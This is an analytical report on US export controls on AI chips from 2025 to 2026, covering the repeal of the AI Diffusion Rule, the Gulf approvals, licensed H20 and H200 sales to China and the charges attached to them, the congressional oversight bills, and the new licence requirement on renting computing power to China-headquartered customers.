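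BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and most of its exceptions. It also removed a control on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The 2025 rule had required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the partner countries and for models weaker than the best published one.

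The foreign direct product rule still applied worldwide, and so did the exception for chip manufacturing, which BIS had added to limit disruption to supply chains. The exception lets private companies outside the D:5 countries and Macau receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such products, so a server factory in Mexico does not need a licence for every batch of components. Ordinary buyers in most of the world again needed no licence, although BIS added five countries to the list of countries where they did need one.

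### Negotiated approvals for the Gulf

BIS announced the end of enforcement on the day President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia for a tour of the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and both wanted to build very large data centres. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that month to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to US companies operating in the country.

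The approvals that followed for local companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements, few details of which it published. Alper and Nellis report that Saudi Arabia also had to give government-to-government assurances, and the department has said that both countries agreed to invest in the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule had required security measures but not investment.

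Measured by TPP, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s. The figure is nearer 90,000 for 16-bit work, because the GB300's advantage is greatest with numbers stored in very few bits. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a national VEU could have held 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 170,000 by the second quarter of 2026. The November 2025 approvals were close to what the abandoned rule would have allowed a vetted company. The plan that Reuters reported went much further. If G42 received 100,000 GB300s in a single year, they would equal about 380,000 H100s, more than a national VEU could have held in 2027.

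### The draft scheme of early 2026

The Commerce Department considered turning this approach into a general rule. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis described a draft under which the conditions for an export would become more demanding as the order grew:

- Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips might still need a licence. To avoid one, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster.
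- Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government to the US government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits by US export control officials.
- For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering whether to require the foreign country to invest in US AI data centres or give security guarantees.

3DTested gives the 1,000-chip threshold in GB300s. If the other thresholds used the same unit, 200,000 chips would be equivalent to about 760,000 H100s, more than twice the maximum for a single national VEU in one country. The draft might therefore have permitted larger installations than the AI Diffusion Rule, subject to conditions. It would also have applied to close allies, which the earlier rule had largely exempted.

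Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could help prevent chip diversion and make the largest installations more secure. But he thought the licence requirements were too broad, and was concerned that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. In response to the reports, the Commerce Department denied any similarity to the Biden rule. It said officials were discussing how to formalise the approach behind the Middle East agreements.

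The department sent the draft to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. An official told Freifeld, also of Reuters, that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) adds that the administration called the discussions preliminary. The government's regulatory agenda had described the planned BIS action only as rescinding "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) in Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. Some form of worldwide licensing may therefore have been under consideration since 2025.

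Three days after the withdrawal, the department invited US companies to form groups and propose exports of complete AI systems, from chips to software. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interprets this as half of a policy that restricts advanced chips through graded review and promotes American technology in approved packages. The graded review never became law. In November, BIS issued its replacement rule, which abolished the worldwide requirement that graded review would have depended on.

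### Published tiers compared with deals

Published tiers are far more predictable than deals, provided the government keeps to them. An operator in Chile could have looked up its limit for each quarter until 2027 and planned a data centre around it. Under a system of deals, the same operator would have to guess what its government needed to offer, because the terms of other countries' agreements are mostly private. But the AI Diffusion Rule lasted only four months before the next administration abandoned it. A deal may last longer for the country that gets one, since the investment it brings gives later administrations a reason to keep it, but it gives other countries no assurance.

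Negotiation gives the United States more bargaining power, but only where a licence requirement already exists. It could ask Saudi Arabia and the UAE for assurances and investment because neither could get advanced chips without its permission. Most buyers in Malaysia could order them without a licence, because BIS enforced no general licence requirement there until November 2026. This helps explain why the administration drafted its own worldwide scheme after denouncing worldwide licensing.

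Officials can also use that power to bargain for the wrong things. Inspections and customer screening make diversion less likely, but a promise to build data centres in the United States doesn't affect where chips in Riyadh end up. If investment can make up for weak security, a rich country with poor safeguards may get better terms than a careful country with less money. Published tiers limit such bargains because officials commit in advance to what they will accept. They also give officials less room to reward a government that does more than the rule requires; the AI Diffusion Rule offered such a government little beyond a doubled allocation.

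Leakage is harder to judge, since BIS never enforced the tiers and the Gulf approvals are recent. A few very large data centres are easier to inspect than hundreds of small buyers, so deals like those in the Gulf probably make physical smuggling less likely at the sites they cover. The greater risk at those sites is that an unauthorised user gains access to the computing power or steals a model trained there. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to contain that risk by limiting how much computing power any company could put in one middle-group country. A deal can include similar protections, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

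Deals also don't cover countries that haven't signed one. A smuggler who finds the UAE closely watched can set up a company in a country with no agreement and no licence requirement. BIS cited this weakness as a reason for applying its controls worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made such smuggling harder, though its small-order exception left a sizeable gap. It would also have given BIS certificates and shipment notices from countries where it otherwise learns little about who is buying. The tiers were therefore better designed than the deals to limit leakage, but most of the benefit would have come from worldwide reporting, which BIS could have required without placing Poland in a lower tier than Germany.

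## What happens when a ban becomes conditional approval?

Neither the AI Diffusion Rule's more favourable tiers nor the Gulf agreements included China. By default, BIS still refused licences for data-centre chips going there. The Trump administration changed this policy one product at a time. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. That summer it allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and in January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip.

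### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS tightened its thresholds in 2023. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) was 2,368, about 15% of the H100's and just under the 2,400 at which BIS began to control chips of its size. But the thresholds did not depend on memory speed, and the H20 could read data from its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3,350. A chip running a language model has to reread the model's weights from memory for each small piece of text it generates, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for this work. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them.

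On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS can use such a letter to impose a requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments that no longer had a market.

In July the administration reversed course, and Nvidia announced that officials had promised it licences. In August Nvidia and AMD, whose MI308 was subject to the same requirement, agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

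By then the Chinese government had begun to object. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. The American licence requirement had closed the market in April, and lifting that obstacle did not reopen it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. A 15% share of that would have been $7.5 million at most.

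### Limits drawn around existing chips

In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The news site ArcaMax quotes his promise that 25% "will be paid to the United States of America". BIS wrote the decision into its January 2026 review policy, with its limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. These figures, rounded from the makers' specifications, show how four chips compare with the limits:

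| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so the two chips have the same TPP. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900 (1,307 × 16), less than 1% below the limit. BIS gave the H200 and MI325X as examples of what the policy covers, and it probably chose the limits to allow them while excluding Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200.

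The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's. Nine months after the administration treated the H20 as too dangerous to sell freely, it was ready to consider exports of a chip much better at training and running models. The administration corrected one weakness of the 2023 thresholds by limiting memory bandwidth. Applicants also have to report the speed of the links between chips, but the administration set no limit on it. That speed matters when a developer joins thousands of chips to train a model.

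### Which conditions can anyone verify?

To get case-by-case review, an applicant has to certify that the sale meets a long list of conditions. Outsiders could detect a false certification much more easily for some of these conditions than for others.

| Condition | Evidence from the applicant | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance matches the application | Laboratory test of samples from each shipment | An independent US laboratory |
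| No delay to US orders | Data on supply and orders | BIS, and US customers still waiting |
| No loss of foundry capacity for US users | Certification with supporting data | The chip designer and its foundry |
| Exports to China and Macau at most 50% of US shipments | Shipment totals | BIS, from company and export records |
| No military or weapons use | Confirmation | US intelligence agencies, in part |
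| Buyer screens its remote customers | The buyer's procedures and a list of certain users | The buyer, or an inspector with its records |
| Buyer protects the chips physically | Description of the site | An inspector on site |

Testing is the easiest condition to enforce. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It chooses the samples and measures processing power, memory and links between chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for every exporter using it until they find another. But the test only confirms a chip's specifications, and those of the H200 were never much in doubt. The requirement also meant routing Nvidia's chips from Taiwan through the United States, which let the government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia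 halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The volume cap is also fairly easy to check, because BIS receives export filings and can ask the manufacturer for its US sales figures. If US customers had received two million H200s by the date of an application, exports to China and Macau could total one million. The cap counts all US shipments since the product's launch, so an older chip can have a large allowance even after American buyers have moved on to better ones. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero. The policy also covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. Together these terms remove the incentive to design chips just below the threshold, a practice that weakened the 2022 and 2023 controls.

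The condition on foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, is much harder to test than the promise about US orders, where a customer whose chips arrive late can complain. The applicant must show that making chips for China will not take capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. An official would need to know what the factory would have made instead, which depends on what customers might have ordered and how the foundry would have ranked those orders. Nvidia and its foundry, TSMC, know far more about this than BIS does, and both earn money from the sale.

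The applicant's account of how the buyer screens customers only repeats the data centre's own description, and BIS would need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect the site. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that nobody will transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Weights are files that a user can copy without moving any hardware. BIS says that it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications. It can check shipments and laboratory results, but a false statement about who uses a Chinese data centre could go undetected for years.

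### From approval to delivery

Licence records are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets congressional committee leaders obtain them. Congressman Gregory Meeks's office cited the act when he and Senator Warren, both Democrats, demanded information about planned chip sales to China. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

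Companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, about 26%. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The other 2.5 million chips were not necessarily refused, since some applications may still have been pending or may have overlapped.

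If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 880,000 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary middle-group country, such as India or Poland, buy the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences over three years. On the H200 assumption, the administration had approved more than 17 times as much computing power for China as the earlier rule would have allowed either country under those licences. The true multiple depends on which models the licences for China covered.

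All four of those companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list mainly restricts dealings with the Pentagon, and BIS uses a separate definition of "military end user" for licences, so it could approve a listed company without breaking its own conditions. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Even so, the Pentagon's and BIS's conclusions about these companies are hard to reconcile.

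How closely BIS examined each case is also in dispute. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If they are right, the published policy of weighing each application on its facts poorly describes what BIS did, and the approval figures reflect political priorities as well as the buyers' merits.

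Few chips shipped at first. On 14 July 2026, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He described exports to both the mainland and Hong Kong as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August, but Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026).

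The main obstacle was now China's own permit system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved imports one case at a time and required companies to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the remaining option, but it lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip stored there has already cleared US controls even if no Chinese developer can use it.

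Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced a halt to these shipments on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. The article, a Reuters story, also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

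The storage figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price of an H200. Either the stockpile is smaller than Reuters's sources believed or it includes many chips for which Nvidia had not yet recorded a sale. In both cases, far fewer licensed H200s were in use in mainland China than BIS had approved. Approvals alone therefore greatly overstate how much computing power the January policy had delivered by November, though the stored chips could still cross the border if Beijing changed its mind.

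### May the government charge for permission?

The government's 15% share of H20 revenue faces two legal objections. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on articles exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The administration's best defence is that the companies agreed to pay, which would make the money a contractual payment instead of a tax or a fee. But they agreed because they needed licences, and if that kind of agreement were enough, the government could avoid the ban on export taxes by making payment a condition of a licence.

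A 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, weakens the defence further. The Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo, which was a poor measure of how much an exporter used the port. A share of revenue also depends on the value of the goods, although BIS does no more work on an application when the chips are expensive.

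The 25% charge on the H200 is easier to defend legally, at least in form. The government collects it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States, before they leave for China. The Constitution permits import duties, and Congress has given presidents wide power to impose them on national security grounds. The fee ban doesn't mention tariffs. An opponent could reply that these chips enter the country only because the licensing policy requires them to be tested in and shipped from the United States. A duty aimed at goods bound for a foreign buyer is much like an export tax, and a court that considered its effect might treat it as one.

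The companies that pay are the most obvious plaintiffs, but they have little reason to sue. If Nvidia won, it would recover some money and might lose the licences. A legally doubtful arrangement can therefore last a long time without a court examining it.

A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would raise about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their final sale price, and less if they used a lower import value. That is a large sum for a licensing programme, though tiny relative to the federal budget. The tariff doesn't make a sale safer. In the earlier model of licence review, it moves part of the benefit of a sale from the seller to the government without changing the harm from a diverted chip. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might prefer to refuse.

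### Do sales keep Chinese developers on American technology?

The case for selling to China rests largely on software. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's tools, and switching to another maker's chips takes time and skilled labour. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to switch. Huawei's tools then improve because more people use them, and Huawei may eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries. Sales also bring in revenue that American companies can spend on research. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reports.

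Opponents argue that China has capable engineers and plenty of electricity but can't make enough good chips, so every H200 relieves its worst shortage. At a hearing in January 2026, Mast said that the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia sold it chips freely. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but warned that more American chips would speed up its AI and military programmes.

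Chinese demand for American chips supports the opponents' premise. Sellers presumably expected buyers when they sought permission to ship 3.4 million of the chips to China, and AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies' need for AI computing power was still growing when Beijing restricted imports of the H200. But strong demand doesn't prove that computing power is China's main shortage, because a company with plenty of chips may still want more.

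After a classified briefing in April 2026, the chairmen of two House committees, Mast and Rick Crawford, reached a similar view. They said in a joint statement that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the American advantage (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Their statement adds only a little evidence, because outsiders can't examine what they heard and Mast was already sponsoring a bill to tighten the controls.

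James reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026, which is close to what Huang's side had predicted and lends that side some support. But Beijing's import limits helped Chinese chipmakers, and domestic makers can dominate a market while still producing fewer chips than customers want.

Chinese companies can therefore be short of computing power and be learning to use Huawei's chips at the same time, and the shortage gives them a reason to learn. It is still unclear whether American sales would stop them from learning.

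The events of 2026 give little support to the idea that chip sales keep Chinese developers loyal to American technology. Washington offered hundreds of thousands of H200s, but Beijing kept most of them off the mainland to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Several internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, enough to help with demanding work, while the import limits left much of the remaining demand to Huawei and other domestic makers. James concludes that the sales came too late for Nvidia. If so, a more generous American policy would have added to China's computing power but done little to keep its developers loyal.

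Supporters can answer that the controls of 2022 to 2025 convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American suppliers. A steady policy of sales might have prevented that, and the brief ban on the H20 in 2025 can only have deepened the distrust. This is plausible, and events in 2026 can't refute it, because nobody can observe how Beijing would have behaved without the controls. But China was subsidising its own chip industry long before October 2022, and even if the earlier controls were a mistake, it doesn't follow that sales in 2026 could undo their effect.

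The argument that Chinese sales fund research is weaker on the figures so far. Nvidia's revenue from China was $2.4 billion in one quarter, about 4% of the $57 billion in total revenue it reported for the same quarter a year earlier. A company of that size does not need Chinese sales to pay for its next chip. An open Chinese market would be worth much more, but Beijing's import policy makes one unlikely whatever Washington permits.

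### Who should decide?

The revival of sales led members of Congress to seek a say in the decision. One proposal, the GAIN AI Act, introduced by Senator Jim Banks in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of that year's defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text. A month later, BIS adopted part of the idea by requiring applicants to certify that exports to China would not delay American orders. Under the BIS version, a cloud company waiting for chips has no right to claim them and must rely on the agency to enforce the seller's promise.

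In December 2025, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, modelled on the procedure for arms sales, under which the administration notifies Congress of a large sale and lawmakers have a fixed time to object. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the draft covered chips at least as capable as the H20. Tom's Hardware instead read the bill as letting companies ship the H20 and MI308 without a licence to buyers that the United States had not blacklisted. Either way, H200 sales would have gone to Congress for review.

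Judging by arms sales, such a review would rarely stop a chip sale. To block an arms sale, both chambers of Congress must pass a resolution, which the president can veto. Congress has never stopped a sale this way. With a notice period, lawmakers would still have learned who the buyers were before the chips left. Instead, Congress and the public saw detailed licence records only months after BIS had approved the sales.

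The White House opposed the bill. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed a post that said it would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China, according to ArcaMax. This objection is serious if the president uses chip sales as leverage in negotiations, since he can't trade a permission that Congress may withdraw. The bill's sponsors wanted it because it would limit him in this way. Roll Call (2026) reports that Mast's committee advanced the bill 42 to 2 in January, so most of the committee members from the president's party voted against his position.

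In July Banks got the act into the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. Sponsors like to add measures to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and a president can't block one section without vetoing the whole bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued that lawmakers should keep the chip provisions out of the bill because they would harm the American industry.

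Congressional leaders decided otherwise. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. The compromise text came out on 8 December with three measures on chips, listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act cover the sale and security of advanced chips, and the Match Act covers the machines that make them. The text went to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days. It would then need the president's signature.

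The AI Overwatch Act would mainly bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. If the act became law in December 2026, the ban would run until at least mid-2028. BIS already presumes denial of licence applications for these chips, so few licensing decisions would change. But the administration could no longer make an exception or raise the limits for Blackwell, as it did for the H200.

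The H200 is a generation older and falls outside the ban that Faisal describes, so BIS could keep judging H200 applications case by case. By December, however, Nvidia had no plans to ship more H200s, and Beijing was admitting few of those Nvidia had already sent.

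## Can a licence requirement reach the remote use of chips?

A Chinese developer can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in Malaysia or Japan, sending them data over the internet and downloading the results. Beijing's limits on H200 imports don't affect this. Renting can also give the developer better hardware. The January 2026 policy on sales to China excludes Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but a Japanese data-centre operator could buy Blackwell chips without a licence and rent them to a company in Beijing. On 19 November 2026 BIS closed part of this gap with an end-use control on data centres.

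### Why renting was not an export

According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS treated computing much as it treated software when it advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside the EAR. A company that let foreigners use a program on its American server did not export the program, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

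This reasoning suits a control meant to stop someone from obtaining the chips themselves, because the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has gone to Beijing. The reasoning suits a control on AI development much less well, because a developer that trains a model on rented chips can download the weights and keep them after the rental ends.

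The gap became harder to defend in November 2023, when BIS began to require a licence for chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. After that, a Beijing company's Japanese subsidiary needed a licence to buy a single H100 but not to rent thousands from a Japanese owner. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration imposed customer-screening requirements on data centres in particular countries and cases, including in its Gulf approvals. But it could do so only where the operator already needed a licence for its chips.

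### What the new control applies to

The new control is § 744.24 of the EAR. It leaves the rental contract alone and regulates the movement of the chips, which is why Wiley concludes that it narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. A company needs a licence if four things are true:

- It is exporting, re-exporting or transferring a covered item. The covered items are the chips in entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090, servers under the related ".z" entries, and associated software and technology. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, is exempt when sold separately.
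- It knows at the time that the item is for use in a data centre, in any country, that will supply computing power to or for another company, directly or indirectly.
- That other company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.
- The computing power supplied exceeds 12 million TPP.

Suppose an operator in Osaka orders 1,000 H100s and has agreed to rent 800 of them to a developer in Beijing. In October 2026 the seller would have needed no licence, because the buyer was an ordinary Japanese company and the rental was not an export. A month later it would have needed one, because 800 H100s come to about 12.7 million TPP. BIS describes the requirement as covering items bound for a data centre that serves customers like the Beijing developer, so the seller appears to need a licence for all 1,000 chips, including the 200 meant for Japanese customers.

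The control depends on where the customer is headquartered, and the data centre can be anywhere. Some early press reports got this wrong. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), for example, described it as a control on data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

The ultimate-parent test stops a Beijing group from renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. It doesn't stop a company founded in Beijing from renting them after moving its real head office to Singapore, provided it has no Chinese parent. BIS tells data centres and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau, which is broader than the headquarters test. A Chinese investor's 30% stake in a Singaporean customer would be a reason to ask more questions, but would not normally make the investor its parent.

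A supplier also can't escape the control by putting American chips into a foreign product. The EAR usually exempt a foreign-made item if controlled US content makes up only a small part of its value, typically no more than 25%. A German company could build a $10 million prefabricated data centre with $2 million of US-origin chips, and the US content would be below that limit at 20%. Morrison Foerster explains that re-exporters can't rely on this exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

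BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of purchases. If the Beijing developer's subsidiary tried to buy 800 H100s in Osaka, officials would presume denial, but if it rented the same chips from the Japanese operator, they would consider the facts of the application. A Chinese company that wants computing power abroad therefore still has a reason to rent it.

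### Counting to 12 million

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the largest number of chips that an operator can rent to these customers without exceeding it:

| Chip | TPP of each | Most chips without exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Hypothetical chip | 40,000 | 300 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operators run as one system, which the rule calls "linked data centers". An operator with 700 H100s in Osaka and another 700 in Tokyo, all rented to Chinese customers, supplies about 11.1 million TPP at each site. Neither site exceeds the threshold if the two run independently, but if they are linked, the total of about 22.2 million does, and the operator's suppliers need licences.

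Large cloud companies routinely run their sites as one system, so the aggregation rule affects them more than it does a local firm with two separate buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation would protect their other orders from the licence requirement. Training a large model requires thousands of processors to exchange data constantly, so separation would also make the rented chips less useful for that purpose. BIS might therefore be content with it.

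It is not entirely clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to significant volumes supplied to "companies" and in another to a significant volume supplied to "an entity". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would use 15.8 million TPP together, but only about 1.6 million each. Both law firms use the word "aggregate" to describe the threshold, which suggests that the ten count together, so a cautious operator would add them up.

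### When the customers change

The control also covers a later change of use. If the Osaka operator already rents 700 H100s to the Beijing developer and wants to rent it another hundred, it must get permission first, even though no chip will leave the building. This duty applies to the owner, the operator or anyone else who makes the change, including a company that bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule had 90 days to obtain a licence.

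The legal basis is the in-country transfer, which includes a change of user or purpose. This is a clever way to regulate a service through rules about goods, but an operator could argue that it was always the user, that its purpose was always to rent out computing power, and that a new customer changes neither. The 2009 opinion would support that argument, because it treated the customer as someone who buys a service and never receives the machine. BIS answers that § 744.24 now defines supplying Chinese companies above the threshold as a distinct end use.

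The control is easier to enforce on new shipments. Data centres replace and add chips every few years, so an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation will have to satisfy a seller that also faces penalties.

### Licences for five more countries

The licence requirement that BIS added for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within each country. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

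This requirement applies regardless of the size of the order or what the seller knows. A Malaysian university that wants a single server with eight H100s now needs a licence. It could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without applying for one under the AI Diffusion Rule, which was supposed to be the stricter rule.

The exemption for US-headquartered companies lets an American cloud company expand in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, as long as its supplier reports the transaction. Its Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence, as does a Japanese operator expanding in Malaysia, even though the Japanese operator needs no licence for the same chips in Osaka. The reports should at least show BIS where American companies are concentrating their chips.

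The exemption lifts only the requirement based on destination. An American cloud company in Malaysia that supplies more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer still comes under § 744.24. This matters because American ownership makes chips less likely to disappear from a warehouse, but BIS can't tell from ownership who is logging in.

A list of five countries also gives operators a reason to build in a sixth. BIS tried to discourage this by warning that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Those countries could face consequences such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. A government that wants to attract data centres now has some reason to care about who their customers are.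 But other governments know that import restrictions on an important trading partner would be expensive for the United States too.

### What can a data centre find out about its customers?

The end-use control depends on knowledge, which the EAR defines broadly. Whether the control is enough depends on what an honest operator would learn if it asked.

The operator should learn quite a lot about a direct customer of this size. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s running all year cost about $13 million. That is too much to charge to a stolen credit card, so the customer will negotiate a contract, and the operator can demand ownership records, speak to the customer's engineers and check where payments come from. A $50,000 check would add less than half a per cent to the first year's bill.

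Resellers are a bigger problem. Suppose a Singaporean company with local owners rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and sublets them to the developer in Beijing. The control covers indirect access, so the arrangement needs a licence if the operator knows about it. But the operator sees a Singaporean customer with genuine papers. IP addresses may reveal users in China, but users can hide their location by connecting through a server elsewhere. The operator can require the reseller to name its customers and can audit the answers, though every extra company in the chain makes this harder.

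Some data centre operators know even less about who uses the chips, because they rent out space and electricity instead of computing. The tenant brings its own servers, and the operator sees little more than how much power they draw. The tenant is then best placed to identify users, and the chip seller has to rely on the tenant's word. The seller's own knowledge is fixed at the time of the sale, when the tenant may not yet have any customers.

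A cloud operator may know exactly who its customers are without knowing what they are using its chips for. Companies pay for private computing partly so that the owner of the machines can't read their data or copy their models. The 12 million TPP limit preserves this privacy, because an operator can count chips without looking at what they run.

### Is the threshold too high or too low?

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of the largest AI developers. If the chips achieved 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for training, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level above which BIS wanted to control model weights in 2025. The new threshold is also less than 5% of the 253 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies in partner countries receive before BIS asked to see their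 certificates.

On this evidence BIS set the limit too low, and operators will have to seek licences for Chinese customers who could not train a leading model. For example, a Chinese carmaker that runs a voice assistant for drivers across South-East Asia might need more than 758 H100s.

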